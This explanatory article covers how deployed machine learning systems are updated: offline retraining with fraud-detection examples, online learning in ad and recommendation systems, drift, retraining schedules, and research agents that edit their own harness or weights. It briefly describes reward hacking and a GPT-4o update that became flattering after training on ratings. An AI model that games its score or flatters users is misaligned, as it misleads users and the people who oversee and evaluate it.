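# How deployed machine learning systems are updated: offline retraining and autonomous self-modification

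## What can change in a deployed machine learning system, and who changes it?

A machine learning system is software whose behaviour comes partly from code people wrote and partly from numbers a computer calculated from examples. Spam filters, video recommendations, medical image readers and chatbots are all machine learning systems. Most stay the same after release until engineers collect newer examples, train a new version, test it and replace the old one. A smaller group of systems adjusts its numbers from live data while running, using a rule that engineers fixed beforehand. In research, mostly since 2025, some systems have begun to rewrite their own code, and a few have begun to change their own numbers. People say that all of these systems "learn", but the word doesn't specify who or what makes the changes.

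### Weights, training and inference

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* describes a model as large sets of numbers, together with code that interprets and uses them. These numbers are the model's weights, also called parameters. Training changes the weights, while inference uses the fixed weights to produce an answer.

A toy spam filter might have only two weights, +2 for the word "prize" and −1.5 for the word "meeting". An email that contains both words scores 0.5, which a standard formula (the logistic function) converts into a 62% probability of spam. This calculation is called inference, and it doesn't change the weights, however many times it runs. If the email was actually legitimate, a training step compares the 62% with the correct answer, 0%, and moves each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. With a step size of 0.1, both weights fall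 by about 0.06, to 1.94 and −1.56, and the same email now gets a 59% probability of spam. Training repeats this step over many examples.

A language model like those behind ChatGPT has billions of weights, while the toy model has two. It trains by predicting the next word in passages of text, such as OpenAI's example "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". Its guesses are largely random early in training and improve as the training process slightly adjusts its weights over millions of sentences.

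Using the finished model does not train it. A chatbot can use a name from the start of a conversation twenty messages later only because the software feeds the earlier messages back in with each new one. The values the model computes are temporary. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, do not count such values as learning unless feedback is deliberately used to update something the system keeps and reuses.

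Training could in principle continue after a model is released, but engineers usually stop it, in large part because it would undermine earlier testing. According to *In-Cell Learning* (2026), the main drawback of letting a released model learn is the loss of certification, rather than the computing time. A released model comes with benchmark results, a red-team review (in which people try to make it misbehave), integration tests and sometimes an outside sign-off. These all apply to one exact set of numbers in the model, so if the numbers change, the model in use is, strictly speaking, untested.

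Training on new material can also make a model worse at what it already does well, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats this as the central obstacle to learning in sequence. In one study it covers, models with 1 to 7 billion weights got worse at domain knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension as they were repeatedly fine-tuned, meaning trained further after their original training.

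A frozen model does not adapt to drift, which is a change in the world or in the incoming data that makes the model less accurate. Google's *Production ML systems*, a teaching text for engineers, describes a model that predicts who will buy flowers. Its makers trained it once, on purchases from July and August. It works for several months and then makes terrible predictions around Valentine's Day.

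Companies that sell access to language models update their services by replacing the model. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* states that each Claude model ID refers to one set of weights, which Anthropic does not update, and that an improved version gets a new ID.

### The parts that can change

A system built on a language model can change while the model's weights stay the same. Ordinary code around the model, called the harness, gives it tools, memory, instructions and a working procedure. This code can change, and so can the instructions and stored memory that it passes to the model. An agent is a model with a harness that lets it take many steps towards a goal, such as editing files and running programs.

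Users notice such changes. In early 2026 people who worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, reported that Claude had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the reports to three changes, none of them a change of weights:

- On March 4 engineers lowered the default amount of reasoning, because long waits made the program look frozen.
- On March 26 they shipped a change that should have cleared old reasoning once from sessions left idle for over an hour. A bug made it clear the reasoning at every later turn, so the agent carried on with less and less record of why it had chosen what it was doing.
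- On April 16 they added an instruction that, among other limits, kept the text between tool calls to 25 words. One later evaluation put the loss at 3%.

Engineers had reverted or fixed all three by April 20. The bug had passed human and automated code review and several layers of tests.

The training data and the update procedure can also change. A data pipeline collects, cleans, labels and delivers the data. The update procedure is the program, including its settings, that turns the data into new weights. Changing either affects every later version of the system, but not the version in use.

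These places differ in how easily people can write to them and how well the change holds. According to Hou and colleagues, weights take the most resources to update and give the most stable recall. External memory takes few resources to write and is easy to read, but the system has to find the right entry each time. The text the model is currently processing is the quickest to change and the first to be lost. Wei, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agent Harness*, add practical reasons to prefer updating the harness. It needs no retraining, it works even for someone who rents a model without access to its weights, and people can compare two versions of an instruction line by line. Two sets of billions of numbers are hard to compare that way, which helps explain why so much work on self-changing agents leaves the weights unchanged.

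The parts also depend on one another. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) points out that new weights change how a model fails, so checks that engineers built around the old failures become outdated. A new harness also changes the inputs the model receives during any later training.

### An update and its test

Write D for the data, U for the update procedure and V for the acceptance test, the check that decides whether a proposed update replaces the version in use. An update is then

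new weights = U(old weights, D), kept only if the new weights pass V.

If the new weights fail the validation check V, the old weights stay in place. In the toy spam filter, the data D was a single email, and the update rule U moved each weight by 0.06. A sensible V would compare the errors of the old and new filters on held-out data, which is test data that was not used in training and that the system being changed has not had access to. If a bad update still gets through, engineers can roll it back by restoring an earlier saved version.

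The same form fits a harness. Wei and colleagues write the new harness as a function of the old one and a batch of records from its runs, and keep the old harness if no revision passes. *Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a V for this setting. It splits the test tasks into two groups and shows the agent its records from only one. An edit passes if the score falls on neither group and rises on at least one.

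V is only as good as what it measures. For example, a test that counted only the spam caught would pass a filter that blocked every email. Reward hacking means raising a measured score without achieving what the score was meant to measure.

### Who controls the update

In offline retraining, people choose D, U and V and approve the result. Training happens separately from the running system, which keeps using its old weights until the replacement is ready.

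In online learning, people fix U in advance and let it run on whatever data arrive, continuously or every few minutes. Nobody reviews each new set of weights before it goes into use, so engineers have to monitor the process constantly. Google advises them to keep earlier snapshots so they can roll back after a faulty training job or corrupted input. The international standard ISO/IEC 22989 uses a near-synonym, "continuous learning". According to the standard, as quoted in AKIT's *continuous learning (1)*, an entry in an Estonian online glossary, this is incremental training during the operation phase of a system's life. Usage varies, and Google also applies "online training" to models that engineers merely retrain often.

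Autonomous self-modification is a lasting change to a system's weights, code or stored instructions that the system itself chooses and puts into effect without a person approving that change. The idea dates back at least to 1947, when Alan Turing spoke of "letting the machine alter its own instructions". Systems can do this in different ways. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) describes how the model in SEAL, a research system from 2025, generates the examples for its own fine-tuning, which then makes a lasting change to its weights. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) rules out training. Its model instead reads its own weights and writes new values into them directly. In one version of the experiment, the surrounding software tests the edit once on reserved practice problems, and the model then decides whether to submit it.

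People can keep control of V while giving up control of the rest. Zhang and colleagues keep the model and the scoring program fixed and allow only the harness to change. Wei and colleagues include the same limit in their definition, under which an agent may revise its internal checks but not the final assessment.

A long series of updates need not be recursive. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes an experiment that trains a model on 20 facts, one after another. Each update acts on weights that earlier updates have changed, but the rule U stays the same from the first fact to the last. The process becomes recursive when an earlier change improves how later ones are made, for instance when an agent rewrites the program that generates its edits and its next edits are better as a result. Recursive self-improvement has several competing definitions,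 but at its core it is self-modification in which the improved system makes the next improvement and is better at making it.

By that standard, the weight-editing experiment of Fan and colleagues is self-modification without recursion, because every session starts from the original weights and no edited model edits itself. The harness experiment comes closer to recursion. The model proposes each edit while running under the current harness, so an accepted edit can affect the next proposal. However, a higher pass rate on ordinary tasks does not show that accepted edits make later proposals better.

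### Four cases

Four questions sort most systems: what changes, what triggers the change, who writes it and who accepts it.

| Case | What changes | What triggers it | Who writes it | Who accepts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter retrained monthly | Weights | The calendar | A fixed training program, on data people chose | A person, after a test on held-out data |
| Recommender updated every few minutes | Weights | New clicks and views | A fixed training program, on whatever arrives | Nobody for each update; automatic monitoring, with rollback |
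| Agent that edits its own harness | Instructions, tools or code | Failures in the agent's own task records | The agent | A test that people fixed in advance |
| Agent that fine-tunes the model it runs on | Weights | The agent's own failures or its decision to train | The agent picks the examples or settings; a training program computes the numbers | A fixed test, or the agent itself |

A computer program calculates the new weights in the spam filter and the recommender, but neither system counts as self-modifying, because the program makes no decisions, even when no person is involved for months. Google Cloud's *MLOps*, a guide to running such systems, describes pipelines that start retraining on a schedule, when accuracy drops, or when the incoming data shift, and that deploy the new model once it beats the current one in automatic tests. A spam filter on such a pipeline updates itself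 in the everyday sense, but people settled the source of D and all of U and V before the first run.

### "The AI keeps learning"

OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* (March 2026 version) says that ChatGPT "improves by further training on the conversations people have with it", unless they opt out. This is a fair description of the product over the years, but the model answering at the moment does not improve from the exchange. The company keeps some conversations, which may go into the training data of a later version. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) reports that deployed language models are updated centrally, in cycles of weeks to months, and not after each user's message. The process is like that of the monthly spam filter, on a larger scale. Niu and colleagues exclude such systems from their survey of learning during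 use because the benefit arrives only through a separate, offline process.

When a user corrects a chatbot's mistake, the chatbot can still make the same mistake with another user later that day. Likewise, one malicious conversation cannot by itself alter the weights that everyone else is using. The delay also gives developers time to decide what to include in D. OpenAI, for example, does not train on its business customers' inputs by default.

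Stored memory can also be mistaken for a change to the model. A chatbot that recalls the name of a user's dog from last week has looked up a saved note, and its weights have not changed. OpenAI treats memory and training separately in its description of Temporary Chat, a mode that neither creates memories nor supplies training data.

Systems that learn cannot be cleanly separated from systems that do not, because they differ by degrees and in several ways at once. A change can last for one session or permanently, and it can affect one user, as a saved note does, or everyone. Even a weight update can be limited in scope. Some experimental models in the survey by Hou and colleagues adjust a small set of weights while they read a single long text. The survey classifies each method by when it learns, where it stores the result and how it makes the update, and it cautions that these categories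 are not mutually exclusive. Changes to memory can also be hard to classify. According to Wei and colleagues, an agent that adds entries to a log under fixed rules has not revised its harness, but one that learns a reusable procedure may have.

Control also comes in degrees. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) defines self-evolution by the "locus of autonomy", as opposed to pipelines in which engineers curate the data and schedule the updates, but it sets no threshold. Its range runs from simple loops of feedback and revised prompts to agents that diagnose and rebuild themselves unaided, which it describes as an aspiration and not yet the norm. Wei and colleagues count an agent as self-evolving even if a person must approve each revision, whereas autonomous self-modification excludes that case by definition. Two agents can therefore draft the same edits to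 their own instructions, but if one needs an engineer's approval to apply them, only the other counts as autonomously self-modifying. An agent whose engineer approves two hundred edits a day without reading them falls somewhere in between.

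## How does human-run retraining work?

Offline retraining is a loop in which a company records its model's inputs and outputs, later finds out which outputs were right, trains a new version on these records, tests it and releases it in stages. *Lecture 6* (Tobin, Le and Rachakonda, 2022), a set of notes from a course for engineers, describes the human part as writing a rule for each stage: what to store, what to label, when to retrain, which data to use, what counts as good enough, and how to tell whether a release has worked. Programs then do most of the work by following these rules.

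Payment fraud is a good example because mistakes cost money and it takes time to learn which payments were fraudulent. The payments company Stripe runs a fraud detector called Radar. According to Stripe's *How we built it*, Radar assesses more than 1,000 characteristics of a payment and decides in less than 100 milliseconds whether to allow it, block it or send it for extra checks. About one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent.

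### From payments to training examples

The loop begins with logging. For every payment, a program stores the inputs the model saw, its score, what happened to the payment and which version of the model was running. Engineers decide what to keep, and they need the inputs as they stood at the time. For example, if engineers recalculate the number of cards previously seen at the buyer's internet address a month later, the count includes cards that turned up after the payment, so the new model trains on information it won't have when it makes live decisions. For *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024), Shankar, Garcia and colleagues interviewed 18 engineers in 2021 and 2022 who keep models running in banking, advertising, autonomous vehicles and other fields. Four of them mentioned this error, called data leakage, which they typically found only after release.

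Each payment then needs a label, fraudulent or legitimate. The usual evidence of fraud is a chargeback, in which the bank returns the money to the cardholder. Chargebacks are slow because the cardholder first has to notice the misuse and then dispute it, as *Predictive Modeling with Delayed Information* (2018) explains in a case study of Microsoft's fraud controls. *TRIDENT-Seq* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives figures from the payments company Ant International. Of the chargebacks on payments from April and May 2026 that the company had seen by late October, 64% arrived within 30 days, 85% within 60, 94% within 90 and 99% within 120.

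A fraudulent payment looks legitimate in the records until the chargeback arrives. If engineers train on payments that are 30 days old, roughly a third of the fraud is mislabeled. If they wait 90 days, the labels are nearly complete, but the newest fraud in the data is three months old. A person has to choose how long to wait. At banks and other regulated companies, slow testing and approval add to the delay. According to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), it can take six months or longer to confirm a suspected problem against real outcomes.

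For many models, no outside source, such as a bank, supplies the correct answers, so people label examples by hand. One engineer Shankar and colleagues interviewed works for a company that hires freelancers to label about 20 examples a day. Another described a two-to-three-year effort to build a labelling operation that could keep up with live data. Labellers also disagree, so someone has to decide which answer goes into the training set.

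Engineers then choose which labelled examples to use. Fraud is so rare that a random sample contains almost none, so they keep most of the fraudulent examples and only some of the legitimate ones. Han and colleagues drew training data from a shopping platform in which 65% of the examples are fraudulent. Engineers weight the test results to reflect real traffic. They also split the data by date, using the oldest payments for training and the newest for testing, because a random split would let a model train on payments made after the ones it is tested on.

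People also think up new inputs for the model. Stripe's engineers study past attacks in detail and meet every week to discuss new kinds of fraud. They look for signals, such as a pattern in throwaway email addresses, then add an input for each one and measure whether it helps. An input that flagged businesses currently under attack helped less than they expected because the model had already learned the pattern from its other inputs.

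### Training and testing a candidate

Training is the most automated step. The main choice for people is whether to start from scratch or from existing weights. Starting from scratch avoids carrying over the effects of earlier bad data, but it also loses what the model learned from older data if the new training set covers only a short period. It also takes more computing, although this depends on the model. Stripe, for example, cut Radar's training time by over 85%, to less than two hours, by dropping one of its two components, so engineers could run several experiments in a working day.

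Starting from existing weights requires fewer labels than training from scratch, but it can preserve old mistakes or cause catastrophic forgetting. Han and colleagues trained one general model on 24.5 million unlabelled payment histories, then fine-tuned a copy for each business. For a digital wallet business, a copy fine-tuned with 76 examples of fraud beat a model of the same design trained from scratch with all 732. This is good evidence for starting from a broadly trained model, but it doesn't show that last month's fraud detector is a good starting point for this month's.

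A program then scores the candidate on held-out payments, using a measure and pass mark chosen by people. Accuracy is a poor measure here because a model that approves every payment is 99.9% accurate when one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent. Ant International interferes with only 0.5% of payments, to avoid annoying customers, so Han and colleagues measure how much of the fraud falls within the 0.5% that the model rates riskiest. By this measure, their model caught 28% of the fraud in the wallet business, against 4% for XGBoost, the type of model behind the company's previous system.

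The test data also need upkeep. Many engineers in the interviews add live failures to the test set to check whether the next version handles them. At one company, three people review the queue of failed predictions once a week. Teams also check whether a better score helps the business. Tobin and colleagues recommend a clear sign-off before release.

### Shadow running, staged release and rollback

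A candidate model can pass tests on old data and still fail on live data, for instance because an input that was always present in the old records sometimes arrives blank. Companies therefore often run the candidate in shadow mode first. It receives the same live payments as the current model, and the company logs its answers without acting on them.

Uber's *Raising the Bar on ML Model Deployment Safety* reports that the company's platform runs over 20,000 training jobs a month for more than 400 uses, and that teams retrain many models daily or weekly. By 2025, shadow tests covered over 75% of its critical online uses. The automatic version of these tests mainly checks for unexpected shifts in the predictions. This catches a broken model quickly, but a fraud team still has to wait for chargebacks to find out whether the candidate model's predictions were better than the current model's.

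Next, the candidate handles a small share of real traffic, in what engineers call a canary release. Uber's platform monitors error rates, response times and processor load, and automatically restores the last good version if any crosses a limit. These signals arrive within minutes, but evidence about fraud takes far longer. Han and colleagues compared their model with the old system on 66 days of payments to small and medium-sized merchants and found 28% lower chargebacks, with a 95% confidence interval from 11% to 42%. A canary release of a few hours has little chance of catching a slightly worse model, since even 66 days of data gave only a loose estimate of a large improvement.

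Ten of the 18 engineers in the interviews described releasing models in several stages. Programs did the retraining, but engineers reviewed the results and authorised each move to the next stage. After full release, an engineer stays on call to deal with alerts, usually for a week or two at a time. One interviewee estimated that 90% of alerts needed no immediate action, so the ones that do are easy to miss.

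Rollback is technically simple because the old weights are still on disk. Five of the engineers mentioned keeping an older or simpler model ready. Engineers also often fix errors by adding rules instead of changing the weights. One model that picks out names in text kept missing the president of Egypt, whose name has many spellings. The engineer added a rule that matched similar spellings, since relabelling the training data would have taken too long. Such rules accumulate, and teams are reluctant to remove them even when a later model makes them unnecessary.

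A staged release delays good models as well as bad ones. Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, simulated different ways of responding to drift on 13 data streams. Removing the canary stage, and with it the possibility of rollback, improved the overall result on 11 of them. But in that comparison they penalized a retraining only as much as a single wrong prediction, which understates the burden of replacing a bad model at most companies.

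### Three kinds of drift, and one imitation

Write X for the inputs and Y for the outcome, fraudulent or legitimate. Sadeghian and colleagues distinguish three changes.

- **Changed inputs.** The mix of X changes, while any given kind of payment remains as risky as before. A shop starts selling furniture, for example, and large orders become common.
- **Changed proportions of outcomes.** The overall frequency of Y changes. Criminals get hold of a large batch of stolen card numbers, and fraud rises from one payment in 1,000 to three.
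- **Changed relation between the two.** The same X now implies a different Y. Small purchases from established accounts used to be safe, but criminals have begun to take over such accounts and spend in small amounts.

These examples call for different responses. The model may handle the furniture orders well if its training data included enough large orders. In the second example, if fraudulent and legitimate payments each look the way they used to, the odds of fraud triple for every payment. A payment that the model scores at 25% (odds of one to three) now has about a 50% chance of being fraud (odds of one to one). Engineers can correct the scores by tripling the odds, without changing the model's weights. (The categories overlap here, since the risk for a given X has also changed.) In the third example, the model has learned something that is no longer true, so it needs new labelled examples.

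Inputs are the easiest part to monitor because they need no labels, but monitoring them alone can raise an alarm over a harmless change and miss a harmful one. In *When to Retrain*, Dasari (2026) found that 190 of the 428 inputs in a public set of 590,000 transactions had shifted between the first half and the second, yet the fraud model did not get consistently worse. Conversely, according to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, fraudsters adapt their methods while keeping the statistical profile of legitimate payments.

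Faulty data can look like drift too. If a software update blanks out the delivery country, the model's error rate rises just as it would if criminals had changed their methods. Retraining would then fit the new model to the fault. One engineer in the interviews described catching this kind of fault by asking why data that should contain 50 US states contained only 40. After a rollback caused by corrupt data, the system built by Sadeghian and colleagues blocks further retraining until the fault clears or a long waiting period ends. If the data were sound but the new model was bad, a severe enough decline can end the wait early.

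### What sets off a retraining

The simplest approach is to retrain on a schedule. In 2018 Stripe was training and evaluating new fraud models every day, according to Finextra's *Stripe boosts fraud prevention with Radar 2.0*. The engineers Shankar and colleagues interviewed retrained at intervals ranging from an hour to several months, and none described a scientific way of choosing the interval. One said the schedule was "like, finger to the wind". Another engineer's team started each run when the previous one finished, because training took three to four hours.

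A measured decline in performance can also trigger retraining. *ChequeMark* (2026), a proposal for detecting fraudulent business deposits, suggests an alert when the 30-day average of the model's main score falls by more than 5%. People would then approve the retraining. No bank has yet used the proposal for retraining. Calculating the score requires labels, so late labels delay the alert.

The remaining option is to retrain when a statistical test finds that the data have changed. *ChequeMark* includes such a test on the most important inputs. Tobin and colleagues advise against this type of test. With enough data, it reports even tiny shifts as significant, though a model can usually tolerate them. A busy payment company that followed the *ChequeMark* proposal exactly might get an alert every day.

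### Deriving a retraining interval

A simple calculation gives a starting point for the calendar. Suppose each retraining costs C, including people's time. A fresh model loses nothing from staleness, and the daily loss then grows by a each day, so that after t days it is at. Over an interval of T days the losses add up to aT²/2, the area of a triangle with base T and height aT. Adding C and dividing by T gives the average daily cost:

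C/T + aT/2

Retraining more often raises the first term and lowers the second. The total is lowest where its slope is zero, that is, where −C/T² + a/2 = 0, which gives

T = √(2C/a)

With C = $5,000 and a = $100, the best interval is √100 = 10 days. The average cost is then $1,000 a day, half from retraining and half from staleness.

The cost changes little near the best retraining interval. Retraining every 7 days costs $1,064 a day and every 14 days costs $1,057, both about 6% more than the best choice, while retraining daily costs $5,050. A rough estimate of the best interval is therefore good enough if it is within a factor of about one and a half, but retraining daily out of habit can be expensive.

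Even a newly trained fraud model has some staleness loss, contrary to the earlier assumption, because its labels arrive late. If the newest usable labels are L days old, the model starts with a loss of aL, and the daily cost becomes C/T + aT/2 + aL. The best interval is still 10 days because aL does not depend on T. But with labels 60 days old, aL is $6,000 a day, six times the other two terms combined. In this example, a company would save far more by getting labels sooner than by adjusting its schedule.

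Losses also rarely grow in a straight line. In Google's hypothetical example of flower sales, most of the loss comes around Valentine's Day, so retraining for the season would be better than retraining at fixed intervals. A stale model can even become accurate again without retraining if the old pattern returns. The formula assumes every retraining succeeds. A company that sometimes releases a worse model should add the expected damage to C, which makes the best interval longer.

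### Research on when to retrain

Dasari compared the three triggers in 3,933 simulated runs on artificial data, network-intrusion records and loan records. Each trigger could start only 5, 10 or 20 retrainings per run, and the old model stayed in service during each retraining. The table shows the average accuracy, in percent, on the artificial data after the change.

| Retraining rule | Sudden change | Gradual change | Recurring change |
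|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70.3 | 71.2 | 56.0 |
| Error rate crosses a threshold | 61.8 | 61.4 | 60.1 |
| Statistical test detects a change in errors | 61.4 | 55.2 | 57.8 |
| Never | 48.9 | 50.1 | 52.5 |

The fixed schedule performed clearly best for sudden and gradual changes. It came last of the three active rules when the data switched back and forth, although the difference was not statistically significant. The threshold rule used up most of its retrainings on random noise before the change came, while the statistical test often missed gradual change altogether. When retraining took longer, the threshold rule's accuracy after a sudden change rose from 49% to 72%, because the delay kept it from using up its retrainings too early.

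This result depends heavily on the cap. A company with no fixed limit would pay for the false alarms and still be able to retrain when the real change arrived. Dasari also used a simple linear model and assumed that labels arrive at once. Late labels would hurt the two reactive rules more, so for fraud the case for a schedule is probably stronger than the table suggests. (When the model also updated itself after every example, none of the rules made a practical difference.)

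*When to retrain a machine learning model* (Regol, Schwinn and colleagues, 2025) accounts for the cost of retraining, which drift detectors ignore. On electricity-price data, a common detector triggered retraining once per run on average, whether the cost was low or high. The best schedule in hindsight retrained 5.6 times when the cost was low and not at all when it was high. The paper's method forecasts the accuracy of the current model and a possible new one, and retrains only when the gain seems to justify the cost. It had the lowest overall cost on six of seven datasets, but on the electricity data it still retrained too rarely when the cost was low, at 2.5 times per run.

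Some models lose little accuracy over time. Zanotti (2025), in *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, tested ten kinds of model that each forecast sales for thousands of products at once, using data from Walmart and online sellers. Retraining less often maintained accuracy and reduced computing costs. A follow-up, *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025), estimates possible savings of up to 75% and finds that for some products the best choice is never to retrain. For these models, a in the formula is close to zero. The result probably doesn't carry over to fraud detection, because fraudsters, unlike shoppers, change their behavior to defeat the model.

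A system can respond to drift without retraining. The one that Sadeghian and colleagues tested retrains only if it detects drift, has enough labels and measures an actual decline in performance. If it detects drift but either of the other conditions fails, it alerts a person and keeps the old model. They had predicted that this system would beat simpler rules everywhere, but it didn't. When retraining was cheap, the rules that retrained often did best. When retraining was more expensive, their system beat retraining on detection, retraining on a schedule and doing nothing on four of the 13 streams, each within a limited range of costs.

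### How language models fit in

Developers of commercial language models follow the same loop, but each round takes much longer and costs much more. The name of a new version often includes a date, as in OpenAI's gpt-4o-2024-08-06. A company that builds a product on a dated version can stay on it while testing the next one on its own tasks, and can run the two side by side before switching. It eventually has to switch, because developers retire old versions.

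As a made-up example of a longer interval, if a new version costs $50 million and the daily loss grows by $10,000 each day, the formula gives a best interval of 100 days.

Feedback from users is a weaker label than a chargeback. A thumbs-up shows that someone liked an answer, but they may have liked it because it was correct or because it was flattering. Training on ratings can therefore make a model more flattering, as happened with a GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. Corrections from people who know the right answer are more useful. *SHERLOCK* (2025) describes a language-model system that reviews risks in online commerce and is trained on such corrections. When a seven-day average of the system's main quality measure falls 5% below its stable level, a program starts a new round of fine-tuning. In a 90-day trial, for example, this happened on day 32, and the measure then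 rose for about a week.

An update that users notice may not change the weights, as the changes to Claude Code showed. Besides rewriting the model's instructions, developers can change the documents it consults. In retrieval, a common arrangement, software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the user's question and adds them to the text the model reads. If a bank raises a fee, an employee edits one page, and the bank's chatbot can quote the new fee minutes later. Such edits handle many changes in the world that would otherwise require retraining. If they cut the growth of the daily loss to a quarter of its previous rate, the best interval between retrainings in the example doubles to 200 days.

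*SR-Fraud* (2026) applies this idea to payment fraud. Its language-model agent uses a stored body of knowledge about fraud, which it revises every week using confirmed outcomes. Each proposed addition must pass fixed tests, including matching at least ten known frauds. The experiments withhold each week's outcomes for two more weeks to simulate slow labels. This delay is optimistic compared with Ant International's experience, where a third of chargebacks took more than a month.

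### Is a fully automatic pipeline already self-modification?

Automated retraining is arguably a form of autonomous self-modification. A pipeline that starts on a timer, then trains, tests and releases a model, makes a lasting change to the system's weights without anyone approving it. *SHERLOCK* describes its own loop as autonomous and "self-evolving". A fraud model also shapes its own training data, because a payment it blocks never produces a chargeback, so the records may never show whether the block was right.

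As with the automatically retrained spam filter, though, the fraud model does not determine how it is changed. If engineers replaced it with one that gives random scores, the alarms would go off sooner, but the pipeline would still collect data, train and test by the same rules. The model's performance affects only when retraining starts. In *SR-Fraud*, by contrast, replacing the language model would change which additions are proposed to the stored knowledge. In the experiments, these additions take effect with no person involved, which makes this a modest case of autonomous self-modification, within limits that people set. The design also allows for a human to review each update in real use, in which case the process would no longer count as autonomous.

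The objection is stronger as a point about oversight. Uber's 20,000 training jobs a month average about 27 an hour, day and night. Many are presumably experiments that never reach a customer, but people probably could not examine every new model closely at that rate. They would control the process mostly through the rules and limits they set beforehand. An automatic pipeline can release a harmful model without anyone noticing, whether or not we call it human-run. Its advantage over a system that designs its own changes is that engineers can read the rules for the next update before it happens.

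## Which deployed systems learn continuously from live data?

The clearest commercial examples of online learning are systems that choose advertisements or recommend videos and products. *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2026) adds financial trading, and notes that systems in these fields sometimes update on every batch of new data. At that pace, operators have to decide how much the system should learn from each observation rather than when to retrain it. Such frequent updates fit the interval formula, because when an update costs almost nothing, C is close to zero and so is the best interval T. By 2025 the code editor Cursor was also training language models on its users' responses, in cycles of a few hours.

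### One click, step by step

*Ad Click Prediction* (McMahan, Holt and colleagues, 2013) described the system Google then used to estimate how likely a person was to click an ad next to search results. Google's ad auction used the estimate to help determine which ads appeared, in what order and at what price. The model worked like the toy spam filter but had billions of weights, only a few hundred of which typically applied to any one ad display.

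Suppose someone searches for "marathon training" on a phone, and a shoe shop has bid to advertise on that search. In a toy model, three weights apply: −3.0 for this ad, +0.4 for the word "marathon" and +0.2 for phones.

1. The weights add up to −2.4, which the logistic function converts into a click probability, p, of 8.3%.
2. Google shows the ad. The outcome, y, is 1 if the person clicks and 0 otherwise.
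3. The program computes the gradient, which says how the model's error changes as each weight changes. Here it is p − y for every weight that applies, so a click gives 0.083 − 1 = −0.917.
4. Each weight moves against the gradient: new weight = old weight − η(p − y), where η is a step size. With η = 0.1, all three weights rise by 0.092, and the next estimate for the same ad and search is 10.7%.

Without a click, the gradient is +0.083, each weight decreases by 0.008, and the estimate falls to 8.1%. A click moves the weights eleven times as far as a non-click. If people click 8.3% of the time, there are eleven non-clicks for every click, so the weights stay the same on average.

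A single step size for all weights works badly, because the system has a lot of data on common words and almost none on a new ad. Google's system gave each weight its own step size, α/(β + √S), where S is the sum of that weight's squared gradients so far. With α = 0.1 and β = 1, the click would raise the weight of a new ad by 0.048, but the weight of a word with about 1,000 earlier displays by only 0.009. McMahan and colleagues measured the benefit with AUC, the chance that a model scores a random clicked ad above a random unclicked one. Separate step sizes cut the shortfall from a perfect AUC by 11.2%, and the team considered even a 1% cut large.

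Separate step sizes also have theoretical support. Theorists judge an online rule by its regret, which Software Engineering Daily's *Online Learning* defines as the gap between the rule's loss and the smallest loss achievable in hindsight. McMahan and colleagues mention one family of problems where regret over n examples grows at least as fast as n^(2/3) with a shared step size, and no faster than √n with separate ones. Ignoring constants, these bounds are 10,000 and 1,000 for a million examples.

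The system had to make a prediction for each example before training on it, so every example could serve as test data first. Engineers received hourly scores of the system's accuracy on the newest data, broken down by country, topic and page layout. Scoring alone didn't block bad updates. McMahan and colleagues describe automatic checks on new kinds of input, but they don't mention an approval step for each new set of weights or say how often the weights were updated.

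### Why advertising suits the method

Most people who click an ad do so within minutes, whereas a fraud team may wait 90 days to learn which payments were fraudulent. A badly chosen ad also wastes only a little screen space, while a wrongly blocked payment can lose a customer. An advertising company can therefore release an update and check afterwards whether it was any good.

Heavy traffic matters because a single click provides very little information. If the true click rate is 8.3%, the observed rate typically differs from it by about 0.9 percentage points by chance over 1,000 displays, and by 0.09 points over 100,000. Google's system made many billions of predictions a day, so it could track fairly small changes quickly. A hospital that reads 50 scans a day could not track such changes as quickly, even if it learned every diagnosis the same afternoon.

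### ByteDance's Monolith

*Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes a recommendation system that ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, built for its BytePlus Recommend product. Most of the system's weights are in tables with a row of numbers for each user, video or other item. The rest form a neural network that combines the rows into a prediction.

When a user clicks or likes something, one program matches the action with the inputs the model received at the time. Purchases can come days after a recommendation, so the program keeps older inputs on disk. A training program reads the matched examples as they arrive and updates a separate copy of the model. About once a minute, the system sends the embedding table rows that have changed to the live model. It updates the live model's network weights only once a day, at a quiet hour such as midnight, because they change slowly.

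Sending only the changed rows keeps updates small enough to be practical. The models usually take up several terabytes, but if 100,000 rows change in a minute and each row holds 1,024 four-byte numbers, the update is about 400 megabytes.

Liu and colleagues tested the benefit of updating quickly on a public dataset of ad clicks. They trained a model on five days of data, then simulated updates over the next two days.

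| Update interval | AUC with online training (%) | AUC without it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 79.66 | 79.42 |
| 1 hour | 79.78 | 79.44 |
| 30 minutes | 79.80 | 79.43 |

Most of the gain came from updating at all. Shortening the update interval from five hours to one added 0.12 points, and shortening it again to 30 minutes added only 0.02. The paper nevertheless concludes that the interval should be as short as possible, citing a week-long live test on one of ByteDance's ad models, in which online training improved AUC by 14% to 18% each day. That improvement is far larger than the public data would suggest. The paper doesn't report how old the comparison model was, so it's hard to tell how much of the improvement came from minute-level updates and how much from replacing a stale model.

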